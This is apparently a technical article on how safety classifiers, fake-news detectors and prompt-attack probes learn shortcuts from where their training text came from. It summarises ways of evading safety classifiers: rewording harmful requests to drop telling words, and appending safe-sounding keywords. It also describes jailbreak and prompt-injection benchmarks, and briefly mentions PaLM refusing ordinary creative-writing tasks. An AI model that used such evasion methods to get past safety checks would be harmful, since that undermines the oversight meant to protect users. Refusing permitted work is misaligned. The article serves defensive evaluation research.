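Some matches are false positives, since the search also caught ordinary uses of words such as "abstract". But the Claude figure comes mostly from an unmistakable opening, "Here is" or something similar, which began 94.7% of Claude-instant's texts. PaLM's most common pattern was refusal. It refused 396 of the 700 creative-writing tasks in one set, and the benchmark kept the refusals as examples of AI writing.

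A detector that Dingfelder and Riess trained on the Claude data was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test texts. When they put a sentence announcing a seven-sentence abstract in front of 560 human-written texts, the detector classified only 68 of them (12.1%) as human.

To clean the data, the researchers deleted the refusals and cut the sentences containing the other patterns. Where this removed too much or too little, they had a language model repair the text. A detector trained on the cleaned data no longer depended on the stock opening and recognised 544 of the 560 altered human texts (97.1%).

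Cleaning the training data did not make the detector better at recognising other AI text. For this comparison, Dingfelder and Riess trained detectors on scientific abstracts written by Claude and tested them on other kinds of writing and on text from other models. The detector trained on the original data had an AUROC of 0.878, whether or not the test texts had been cleaned. The one trained on cleaned data scored about 0.85. The first detector had evidently learned other cues that it could use when the stock openings were missing, so a good score on new data does not rule out a serious weakness.

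The same leftovers can easily end up in a safety dataset. A builder who asks a language model for harmful texts will get some refusals. If these stay in the data labeled "harmful", the classifier learns to treat an apology as a sign of harm.

Less obvious clues can make a detector misjudge writing by particular groups of people. In the best-known case, from 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but almost none of the American ones, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, which reprints the results. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

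The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words. Machine-written text often has low perplexity, but so does writing by people with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them as machine-written, even though an AI had now edited them.

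The detector company Turnitin responded that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts. More recent evaluations suggest that the errors vary greatly between detectors. *Style as a Confound* ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional editors had revised them. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, any flag is almost certainly an error. Five of the detectors show the range:

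| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to label the manuscripts machine-written and MAGE less likely to, although the authors and the content stayed the same. Short texts don't explain the errors, since half of the original manuscripts were longer than 950 words. The study used the detectors as supplied, so some of the extreme rates may come from badly chosen cutoffs. It included no machine-written text, so it doesn't show how much of it Binoculars would catch. It also had no native writers for comparison, and one of its three authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

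The direction of the bias can change with the language, so a builder can't assume that a clue will affect the same people in each one. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the English result. A detector that treats predictable text as machine-written would therefore tend to flag the non-native writers less often than the native ones.

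### Keywords and stock phrases in safety data

Tasawong and colleagues studied WildGuard, an openly released safety classifier trained largely on synthetic prompts. The five words or symbols most strongly associated with safe prompts in its training data were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts tended to be questions, while harmful ones tended to be commands such as "Write a blog post". This difference is a clue to how the developers generated the examples, and it would exist even if one model had written all of them.

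To test whether classifiers had learned such associations, the researchers made strings of words chosen at random from the 100 most typical of harmful prompts. The strings were meaningless, so they counted as safe. WildGuard and a second classifier, NemoGuard, rejected longer strings more often, and rejected these strings more often than strings of random words. This suggests that the classifiers had learned the associations, but users are unlikely to write strings of menacing words, and some builders might want a classifier to flag them.

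In another experiment, the researchers added words typical of safe prompts to the end of 683 real harmful prompts, leaving the harmful requests intact. With enough added words, NemoGuard accepted 135 of the prompts and WildGuard accepted 20. Their ordinary error rates on this benchmark suggest they would have accepted about 40 and 5 without the additions. The added words therefore affected both classifiers, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the harmful prompts.

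The results on whole benchmarks are mixed too. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, it was right 98.4% of the time on XSTest, whose safe prompts are mostly questions, but only 39.9% of the time on OR-Bench, whose safe prompts contain fewer of the safe keywords. Part of this difference arises because the researchers used only the hard subset of OR-Bench's safe prompts. XSTest's harmful prompts also contain far more safe keywords than harmful ones, so a classifier that only counted keywords would accept most of them. WildGuard flagged 91.5% of them, which is evidence against a pure keyword explanation.

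Tasawong and colleagues also tried to correct for the influence of keywords. They estimated that influence by shuffling the words of each prompt and running the classifier on the result, then subtracted this score from the original one. At full strength, the correction for harmful keywords raised the share of flagged prompts that were harmful from 69.2% to 75.0%, averaged over six benchmarks. It also lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%, because the keywords had been helping the classifier catch harmful prompts as well as causing errors.

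Probes can depend on words much more heavily. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed telling words from the prompts. A value below 0.10 means that the probes ranked nearly all harmful prompts below the harmless ones. Losing information alone would have lowered the AUROC only to about 0.5, so the altered prompts must still have contained a cue that the probes scored in the wrong direction.

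The wording of widely used benchmarks makes such dependence easy to miss. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) listed the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test chatbots and to build further datasets. Many were openly incriminating, such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught", which someone with bad intentions has good reason to avoid saying.

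Golchin and Wetter also compared every request with every other in the same collection. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, at 16%, but its comparison sample had only 3.5%. After they merged near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank to 207 requests. If a builder splits the full collection at random, versions of the same request will land in both the training and the test data, and a classifier that has memorised them will appear to understand them. The builder therefore needs to remove duplicates before splitting the data.

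Golchin and Wetter reworded requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the overt language while keeping the intent. The average share that ten chatbots answered harmfully rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. These figures don't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the rewording changed more than individual words and a language model judged the answers. Although they come from chatbots, not separate safety classifiers, they show that a model can do well on these benchmarks and still answer harmfully when requests with the same aims use less obvious language. A classifier trained with AdvBench as its harmful examples and ordinary chat as its harmless ones could easily learn AdvBench's phrasing.

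### Available clues and used clues

The audit shows that a clue is available, but not that a trained classifier uses it. In MSSBench chat, for example, image size predicted the label very well. Barrios and Barrios padded all the images to the same dimensions and scored four models again. AUROC fell by only 0.013 and 0.006 for the two models that had ranked the cases best, so they had hardly used image size. The commercial models also did not do measurably worse on the 212 cases that the size rule got wrong.

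LinuxArena gives a similar result for a monitor. Demirkiran and Ernstberger divided the trajectories into four groups by command length, so that length varied little within each group. Within the groups, length alone had an average AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.896 for the monitor. The monitor must have been using something besides length, though the groups were too coarse to rule out some influence of length.

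A correlation between a clue and a classifier's decisions doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the clue. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a monitor, blocked safe AgentDojo steps with the "information" tags 10.5 percentage points more often than safe steps without them. But rewording the tags did not change how often it blocked steps on average. Steps with tags also differ in their requests and histories, which may explain the gap.

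An audit can miss clues to origin because it covers only those that somebody thought to measure. Barrios and Barrios corrected MSSBench chat so that image size no longer predicted the label, which required cutting 600 pairs of images to 88. A classifier that read only the file properties still reached an AUROC of about 0.60 on the remaining pairs. The photographs from the two sources may also differ in style, which the correction did not address.

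## Testing every combination of origin and harm

A builder can check whether a trained classifier relies on origin by running it on a crossed test set, which contains every combination of origin and harm. The simplest version has four cells: harmful human text, harmless human text, harmful machine text, and harmless machine text. Comparing the two harmless cells shows how the false-positive rate differs by origin, and comparing the two harmful cells shows the same for the false-negative rate.

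Builders who generate only harmful examples have no harmless machine-written text, so they have to create some before they can measure the false-positive gap.

### Fake-news detectors in 2023

Su and colleagues ran such a test in 2023, using that year's ChatGPT and detectors built on small language models released between 2018 and 2020. They started with GossipCop (entertainment) and PolitiFact (politics), two collections of real and fake news articles written by people. They gave ChatGPT the titles and descriptions of fake articles and asked it to fabricate articles to match. They called the extended collections GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++.

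They then trained ten detectors on human-written real news, human-written fake news and machine-written fake news. There was no machine-written real news in the training data, so every machine-written article was fake. To fill the fourth cell of the test, they had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles. One detector, RoBERTa-Large, had these accuracies on GossipCop++:

| | Real news | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
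| Human-written | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| Machine-written | 24.2% | 99.9% |

The detector flagged 75.8% of the machine-written real articles and 19.1% of the human-written ones, a false-positive gap of 57 percentage points. It missed 22.0% of the human-written fake articles and 0.1% of the machine-written ones, a false-negative gap of 22 points.

Its overall accuracy of 84.9% and AUROC of 0.94 did not reveal this. The accuracy figure covers only the three groups in the training data. The percentages imply a test set of 1,634 human-written real articles and 817 of each kind of fake article, so machine-written fake news made up a quarter of the test and accounted for only one error. Adding the 817 paraphrased real articles would lower the accuracy to 72.8%. The detector would then look mediocre, but the score would not show that it rejects three quarters of machine-paraphrased real news. A pooled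 score can therefore hide the fault even when the test set includes all four combinations of origin and harm.

All ten detectors had false-positive gaps of 35 to 57 points on GossipCop++. Choosing the detector with the best overall accuracy would not have helped much, because DeBERTa-Large, the most accurate at 88.2%, had a gap of 54 points.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is accurate. On PolitiFact++, RoBERTa-Large's gap was only 5 points because it wrongly flagged most real news of both kinds, including 70% of the human-written articles and 74% of the machine-written ones.

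Su and colleagues looked for features that might explain the results, such as punctuation, word types and emotional tone. Most differed significantly between human-written and machine-written fake news. Average word length and the number of quotation marks separated machine-written fake news from both real and fake human-written news. They did not separate real human-written news from fake, so they are evidence of an article's origin but not of its truth.

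The researchers also trained simpler models on these features, then retrained them after manually removing the features that differed between human-written and machine-written fake news. This narrowed the false-negative gap. On GossipCop++, the share of human-written fake news that a logistic regression caught rose from 47.3% to 53.9%, while the share of machine-written fake news it caught fell from 95.8% to 86.5%. But the removal also discarded useful information, and accuracy on human-written real news fell from 77.1% to 71.5%.

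### Adding the missing cell to the training data

Su and colleagues' main fix was to add ChatGPT's paraphrases of real articles to the training data. RoBERTa-Large's accuracy rose from 24.2% to 90.7% on machine-written real news, and from 78.0% to 84.5% on human-written fake news. The other nine detectors also reached at least 89% on machine-written real news from GossipCop++, and their accuracy on human-written fake news rose by 6 to 13 percentage points.

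The table of repaired detectors omits results for human-written real news and machine-written fake news. A detector can catch more human-written fake news by flagging more human-written news of every kind, and only the results for human-written real news would show whether this had happened.

A follow-up with the same lead researcher reports all four cells. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, trained the same ten models on different mixtures of news. Some of the results for RoBERTa-Large on GossipCop++ were:

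| Training data | Human real | Machine real | Human fake | Machine fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human real and human fake | 83.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 85.4% |
| Human real, with fake news half human and half machine | 80.7% | 19.5% | 75.4% | 99.8% |
| All four kinds equally | 66.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 99.3% |
| Machine real and machine fake | 85.4% | 85.7% | 43.7% | 99.5% |
| Machine real and human fake | 29.0% | 94.7% | 92.2% | 4.4% |

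The third mixture, which replaces half of the second mixture's human-written real news with paraphrases, had much the same benefits as the original repair, but accuracy on human-written real news fell by 14 points. Average accuracy across real and fake human-written articles also fell, from 78.0% to 75.3%, so the detector had not become better at judging human-written news.

The training proportions may explain this. In the second mixture, a third of the human-written articles were fake, and in the third mixture half were. A detector that learns these proportions will flag more human-written articles, whether they are true or not. The same effect may account for some of the improvement in the original repair.

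Average accuracy on machine-written news improved much more, from 59.6% to 93.0%, but this may overstate how well the detectors identify fake news. ChatGPT invented the fake articles from a title and description but paraphrased the real ones from existing articles, and the fake ones were shorter on average. The detectors could have been partly recognising which task ChatGPT had performed. This may also explain why the false-positive gap reversed. After training on equal amounts of all four kinds of news, all ten detectors wrongly flagged human-written real news as fake more often than machine-written real news, by 10 to 20 percentage points.

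Training only on human-written news worked surprisingly well. RoBERTa-Large was about as accurate on machine-written news as on human-written news, and the ten detectors' false-positive gaps ranged from −6 to 4 points. When trained only on machine-written news, however, RoBERTa-Large caught just 43.7% of human-written fake news. A builder with enough human-written harmful examples may not need synthetic ones, but builders usually generate those because human-written ones are scarce.

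The last mixture shows that the training data can determine the direction of the error. When machines had written all the real news in training and people all the fake news, the detector caught only 4.4% of machine-written fake news and passed the rest as real. Replacing a third of the fake training articles with machine-written ones raised that figure to 98.0%. But when all the real news in training was human-written, the same replacement cut accuracy on machine-written real news from 79.9% to 21.5%. The researchers tried no share between zero and a third, so a smaller one might have the same effect.

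They recommend training on human-written data if the detector will be used on similar news, and including some machine-written data if it must work on other kinds, because accuracy then falls less from one collection to another. For RoBERTa-Large, the advantage of adding machine-written data was uneven. On PolitiFact++, training on all four kinds of news gave better results than human-only training in three cells, but lowered accuracy on human-written real news from 31.4% to 22.2%.

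Both studies used a single generator. PolitiFact++ contains only 97 fake articles of each origin, so its results are imprecise. For example, the share of its human-written fake articles that RoBERTa-Base caught fell from 61.9% to 58.8% after the original repair, a difference of three articles.

### Judging origin and truth separately

In *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o paraphrase every item in four Urdu news datasets. They labelled the originals and paraphrases as human true, human fake, machine true or machine fake. Each original had one paraphrase with the same truth label, so origin could not predict truth.

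They compared a single model that chose among the four labels with a pair of models, one for origin and one for truth. The pair did better on every dataset:

| Dataset | One four-label model | Two separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind Urdu | 75% | 77% |
| UFN2023 | 82% | 87% |
| UFN Augmented Corpus | 90% | 94% |
| Bend the Truth | 68% | 81% |

On Bend the Truth, the F1 score for machine-written fake news rose from 0.58 to 0.74, still below the 0.85 for human-written fake news. These scores do not measure the gaps by origin, because they also count mistakes about origin. If a model labels a true machine-written article "human true", the answer counts as wrong even though the model judged the article's truth correctly. To measure the gaps, a builder has to count only mistakes about truth.

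Balancing origin did not remove other shortcuts. In Ax-to-Grind Urdu, human-written fake items averaged 59 words and true ones 19, and the paraphrases had nearly the same lengths. When Ali and colleagues trained the truth model on this dataset and tested it on full-length articles, it classified almost all of them as fake. The true and fake headlines also came largely from different publishers.

### Building the four cells

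The simplest way to match topics across origins is to start with human-written texts, both harmful and harmless, and have a language model write a counterpart to each. The builder should use the same instructions for both labels, as Ali and colleagues did. Otherwise the harmful and harmless machine-written texts may differ in ways unrelated to harm, as they did in GossipCop++.

A model that rewrites a human text directly may copy much of its wording. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, extracted the facts from each of 3,000 human-written posts about disasters and had a model write a new post from the facts alone. They were testing detectors of AI-written text, but the method would also work for many harmful and harmless texts.

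Human and machine-written posts with matched content can still differ in form. Zhou and Zhan found that a classifier with only seven surface features, drawn from cues such as hashtags, links, punctuation and length, could separate the original posts from the machine-written ones with an AUROC of 0.784. They also trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of OSM-Det, an existing detector of AI-written social-media posts. When they evened out the surface differences, the linear classifier's AUROC on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. If a harm classifier shows a gap between human and machine-written posts on such a set, it may be reacting to missing hashtags rather than to anything else about machine writing. The builder can check by evening out these features and running the test again.

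The two harmful cells should also be about equally hard to classify. A model may refuse to rewrite the most extreme human texts, which leaves the machine-written cell with milder ones. When a rewrite is missing, the builder should drop the matching human text from the comparison.

#### Checking that the label survived

Paraphrasing can make an article's original label wrong. If the model adds an invented detail to a true article, the article is no longer true, and a classifier that flags it is correct. The model may also soften a false claim until it is nearly true. Either change can make the classifier look worse than it is.

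Ali and colleagues had three native speakers compare 1,008 paraphrases from one dataset with the originals. About 9% had minor discrepancies, mostly added context. The researchers then examined the 712 paraphrases in that dataset whose length differed from the original's by 20%. In 403, GPT-4o had added information. In 209, it had made a request, such as asking for the article, instead of paraphrasing. The other 100 began with a phrase such as "Certainly!". The researchers rewrote their instructions, regenerated the faulty texts and checked the paraphrases again by hand.

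Automatic similarity scores are a weaker check. Su and colleagues reported an average similarity of 0.95 between real articles and their paraphrases. They also had people rate readability, authenticity and style, but these ratings do not show whether the paraphrases kept each claim. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, found paraphrases that scored highly for similarity even though their emotional tone had changed.

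For *MANTIS* (2026), a study of rewritten news, two annotators checked 60 pairs and agreed after discussion that 58 preserved the claims. Because the sample is so small, the true share of pairs with altered claims could be as high as 11%.

#### Using several generators

One generator is not enough, because a classifier may react differently to each. Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, had three models rewrite the same fake articles about US politics. He kept the 906 articles for which a majority of three AI judges agreed that each rewrite preserved the false claim. The detectors had trained only on human-written news, and their F1 scores for fake news were:

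| Detector | Original articles | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, logistic regression | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| Word frequencies, support vector machine | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

Claude's rewrites were by far the hardest for DeBERTa but the easiest for the other three detectors. Testing DeBERTa only on GPT-4o's rewrites would have shown less than half of the drop.

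#### How many texts each cell needs

If a classifier flags shares p₁ and p₂ of the texts in two cells of n₁ and n₂ texts, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For RoBERTa-Large on GossipCop++, this gives a false-positive gap of 56.7 points, plus or minus 3.5. With 97 texts in each cell and rates near 50%, the margin would be 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 770 texts per cell. Measuring the gap to within one point when false-positive rates are about 1% also takes roughly 770 texts per cell.

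Several published comparisons use far fewer examples. *MANTIS* reports a training method that makes rewriting overturn fewer correct verdicts on PolitiFact, 7.51% instead of 8.64%. That test set has 90 articles, so the improvement is about one article.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent. If each machine-written text is a rewrite of a human-written one, the builder can compare the verdicts within each pair instead. Suppose a classifier flags only the machine version in 60 of 500 harmless pairs and only the human version in 20. The flag rates then differ by 40 out of 500, or 8 percentage points. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an imbalance, according to McNemar's test, which uses only the 80 pairs with differing verdicts. *SoK* (2025), a review of machine-written phishing, uses McNemar's test to compare detectors' verdicts on the same phishing inputs across generators.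 It first applies Cochran's Q test to check for any difference among several generators.

Generating many versions of each text adds less information than collecting the same number of separate texts. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes a dataset of phishing, spam and valid email whose 19,800 synthetic variants come from only 3,300 real emails. All versions of one email should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. Ali and colleagues ensured this by setting aside the test items before generating any paraphrases.

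#### Reporting the results

The builder should report the number of texts, the number flagged and a confidence interval for each cell, with each generator listed separately. AUROC is also worth calculating separately for human-written and machine-written text, to show whether the classifier can rank texts by harm when origin doesn't help.

Cells of equal size make faults easier to find but rarely resemble real traffic. To estimate performance in use, the builder can weight each cell by its expected share of that traffic. Suppose a platform receives 900 real and 100 fake articles, with half of each machine-written. At the error rates above, RoBERTa-Large would flag about 516 articles, of which 341 would be real news written by machines and only 89 would be fake.

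### When rewriting makes fake news pass

Su and colleagues' detectors treated machine writing as a sign of fake news. In Mehdiyev's tests, detectors made the opposite error and accepted fake articles as real. Each comparison used the same human-written real articles, so the lower scores come entirely from the fake articles the detectors missed. DeBERTa's score of 0.738 means it missed about 40% of Claude's rewrites.

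The training data probably explains much of the difference. Mehdiyev's detectors had never been trained on machine-written text, so nothing in their training linked it to fake news. Their fake examples came from highly partisan websites and their real ones from mainstream political reporting. All three language models shortened the fake articles' sentences by 26% to 32% and roughly halved the frequency of exclamation marks, which removed some of the signs of partisan writing.

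The instructions given to the model also matter. Mehdiyev asked for a different style, while Su and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write an article to fit a fake headline. Their published example opens with "In a shocking move". That may be why eight of the ten detectors that Su, Cardie and Nakov trained only on human-written news caught machine-written fake news more often than human-written fake news.

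Mehdiyev did not have the models rewrite real news, so his results do not show why DeBERTa classified Claude's rewrites as real. It may associate Claude's writing with real news, or the rewriting may have removed the clues it used to detect fake news.

Other studies suggest that detectors respond to tone. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used language models to make articles more positive, negative or neutral without changing the facts. Detectors tended to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. *MANTIS* made fake news sound more credible and real news more sensational. All four language models in its diagnostic test became less accurate under at least one kind of rewriting. Machines wrote all the altered versions in both studies, so machine-written articles can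 be wrongly classified as either real or fake.

The effect can be strong enough to reverse a detector's judgment. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested language models that judged news without special training. On one dataset, where guessing would have been right half the time, a LLaMA model was right about 37% of the time on the two most damaging sets of rewritten articles and 59% of the time on the other two.

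Das and Dodge had three models paraphrase both real and fake news items about COVID-19, and all 17 of their detectors were less accurate on the paraphrases. One detector's accuracy fell from 93.0% on the originals to between 87.7% and 92.2% on the paraphrases. Because these results pool real and fake news, they don't show whether the detectors passed more fake news, flagged more real news, or both. On LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements with six levels of truth, accuracy was not consistently higher on either the originals or the paraphrases.

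A builder can separate the effect of tone from that of authorship by adding a second machine-written version of each text. Zhou and Zhan did this by having a model make its own factual posts more emotional. They also included a version of each human post lightly proofread by AI, to test whether a little help changes the result. One of their detectors scored the machine's factual and emotional posts differently, so it was responding to tone as well as authorship. In a test of a harm classifier, the first machine version should keep the original's tone, and only the second should change it.

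## Holding out whole datasets

A crossed test set needs harmful and harmless text from every origin, which most public collections lack. A builder with several labelled datasets can also leave each one out of training in turn and test the classifier on it. This shows how well the classifier works on text from a source that was not in its training data.

### How the test works

A leave-one-dataset-out test has five steps:

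1. Group the texts by dataset, merge datasets that share a construction, and remove texts that appear in more than one.
2. Set one dataset aside and train the classifier on all the others.
3. Score the texts in the missing dataset, using a cutoff chosen without it.
4. Repeat for every dataset, training a new classifier each time.
5. Compare the results with ordinary cross-validation on the same texts.

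In ordinary cross-validation, the builder randomly divides all the texts into, say, five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so every dataset supplies both training and test texts. If one dataset contains only attacks, the classifier can label its test prompts correctly by recognising the dataset, without detecting any attack. If the whole dataset is left out of training, the classifier can't learn to associate it with a label.

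The counts in the benchmark that Fomin assembled imply that always choosing the more common label in a prompt's source dataset, without using the prompt's text, would be right about 90% of the time. Ranking the prompts by the share of attacks in their dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.97.

A dataset with only one label has no AUROC of its own, because AUROC compares harmful examples with harmless ones. The builder can instead report the share of attacks caught or harmless prompts passed, or compute one AUROC from the pooled scores of all the held-out datasets. But the pooled scores come from different classifiers, and if their scales differ, the pooled AUROC can fall even when each classifier ranks prompts well.

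David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, ranked each dataset's attacks against one shared pool of harmless prompts so that every attack dataset would have an AUROC. This can hide poor separation between attacks and harmless prompts from the same dataset. Attacks from Jayavibhav, a collection in which about half the prompts are injections, had an AUROC of 0.95 against the pool. In Fomin's earlier study, a probe on the same language model separated that collection's attacks from its own harmless prompts with only 69.1% accuracy, and a different cutoff would hardly have helped. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but attacks are probably easier to distinguish from another dataset's harmless prompts than from those in their own.

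The cutoff should be the same for every dataset, since a deployed classifier won't know which dataset its input resembles. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested a commercial detector on 16 public benchmarks using a single cutoff, chosen to keep false positives at or below 1%. They also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test and reported each benchmark separately. The detector did much worse on one benchmark, which would have been hard to see in an average. They attributed the result to that benchmark's unusual role-playing format.

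### Fomin's benchmark of prompt attacks

Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts are plain requests for harmful content. Others are jailbreaks, which use role-play or similar framing to get around a model's safety training, or prompt injections, which are meant to hijack a model with new instructions, often hidden in an email or document it reads. The rest are attempts to extract a secret password. Two of the password datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them for this test.

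The classifiers were linear probes that read a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin trained them on four models:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the chance of ranking a random attack below a random harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Cross-validation was also almost no help in choosing between the four models, which all scored at least 0.996.

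The official test sets that come with some of the datasets didn't reveal the problem either. On those, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997. Its accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets was:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Official test set | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
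| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Mosscap provides some of the best evidence that the probe recognised a dataset. Its prompts come from a game in which players tried to make a chatbot reveal a password, and Fomin counted all of them as attacks. But *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by the security company HiddenLayer, describes Mosscap as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and benign prompts. If more than 0.5% of the test prompts are benign, a probe that flags 99.5% of them must be flagging some benign ones. The probe could easily have used the shared system prompt, which tells the model to guard a secret password, as a cue. If the review is right, some of the prompts that the probe did not flag when Mosscap was held out may also not have been attacks.

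Holding out Enron, a collection of company emails, raised the share of its harmless emails that the probe flagged from 0.8% to 17.4%. The training data still included emails from LLMail and BIPIA, but all of LLMail's prompts and 95% of BIPIA's are attacks. Removing Enron took away most of the harmless emails, so the probe may have learned to treat emails as suspicious. A classifier trained on all the datasets may therefore raise fewer false alarms on email in deployment than this test predicts.

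The results also varied greatly between datasets and models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the output of an AI agent's tools, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Some of the low figures are due to the cutoff rather than to how the probe ranked the examples. The best cutoff ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out datasets, while Fomin's main results used 0.5.

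Fomin chose which layer and token position to read in each model partly by their performance on held-out datasets. That makes the held-out scores slightly too favourable. Pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes may have had the opposite effect.

### The retention score

Fomin used sparse autoencoders to look for shortcuts inside the probes. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as role-play or text formatted as an email. A linear probe trained on these features gives each one a coefficient, and a large positive coefficient means the feature counts strongly towards "malicious".

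Fomin then checked whether each coefficient survived the removal of any single dataset. If wⱼ is the coefficient of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient after training without dataset i, the retention score is:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
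| Tells the model to ignore its instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Begins with an email subject line | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.10 |

Both features have the same coefficient in the full classifier. The email feature gets nearly all of its weight from dataset B, so its lowest ratio is 0.2 / 2.0, or 0.10. If removing a dataset reversed a coefficient's sign, the ratio would be negative.

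Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was at or below 0.5. By this definition, 14 (28%) of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts for Llama, and 22 (44%) were for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama, the share is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Six of the 14 Llama features were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have passed a simpler check. One of them kept only 3% of its coefficient when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. It looked like a good sign of an attack in the combined data, but its weight came almost entirely from that dataset.

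A low score still doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a feature that detects a genuine kind of attack found in only one dataset will also lose its coefficient when that dataset is held out. Mosscap accounted for six of the Llama features with low retention, and it supplies almost all of the benchmark's password-extraction attacks, so some of those six may detect password extraction, which is what a builder would want.

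Fomin also removed all 14 features from the Llama classifier. Its average AUROC on held-out datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866, rising by 2.8 points on Deepset and falling by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin attributes the small average change to other features carrying the same information, which is plausible because the autoencoder has about 131,000 features. But the result would look the same if these 14 features had little to do with the gap, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause it.

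### Repairs that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. The table gives the change in overall performance on held-out datasets:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a model that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
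| Weighting by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving every attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Reweighting was unlikely to work on the single-label datasets. Mosscap, for example, has no harmless prompts to give more weight to, so a classifier that recognises Mosscap prompts can still predict their label from that alone.

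In the adversarial training, a second model tries to identify the dataset from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier learns to make this harder. This is a problem for the eleven datasets in Fomin's benchmark that have only one label. Among them, the dataset determines the label, so a representation with no information about the dataset would have none about the label either. The method helped on some datasets and hurt on others, and Fomin found no settings that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results.

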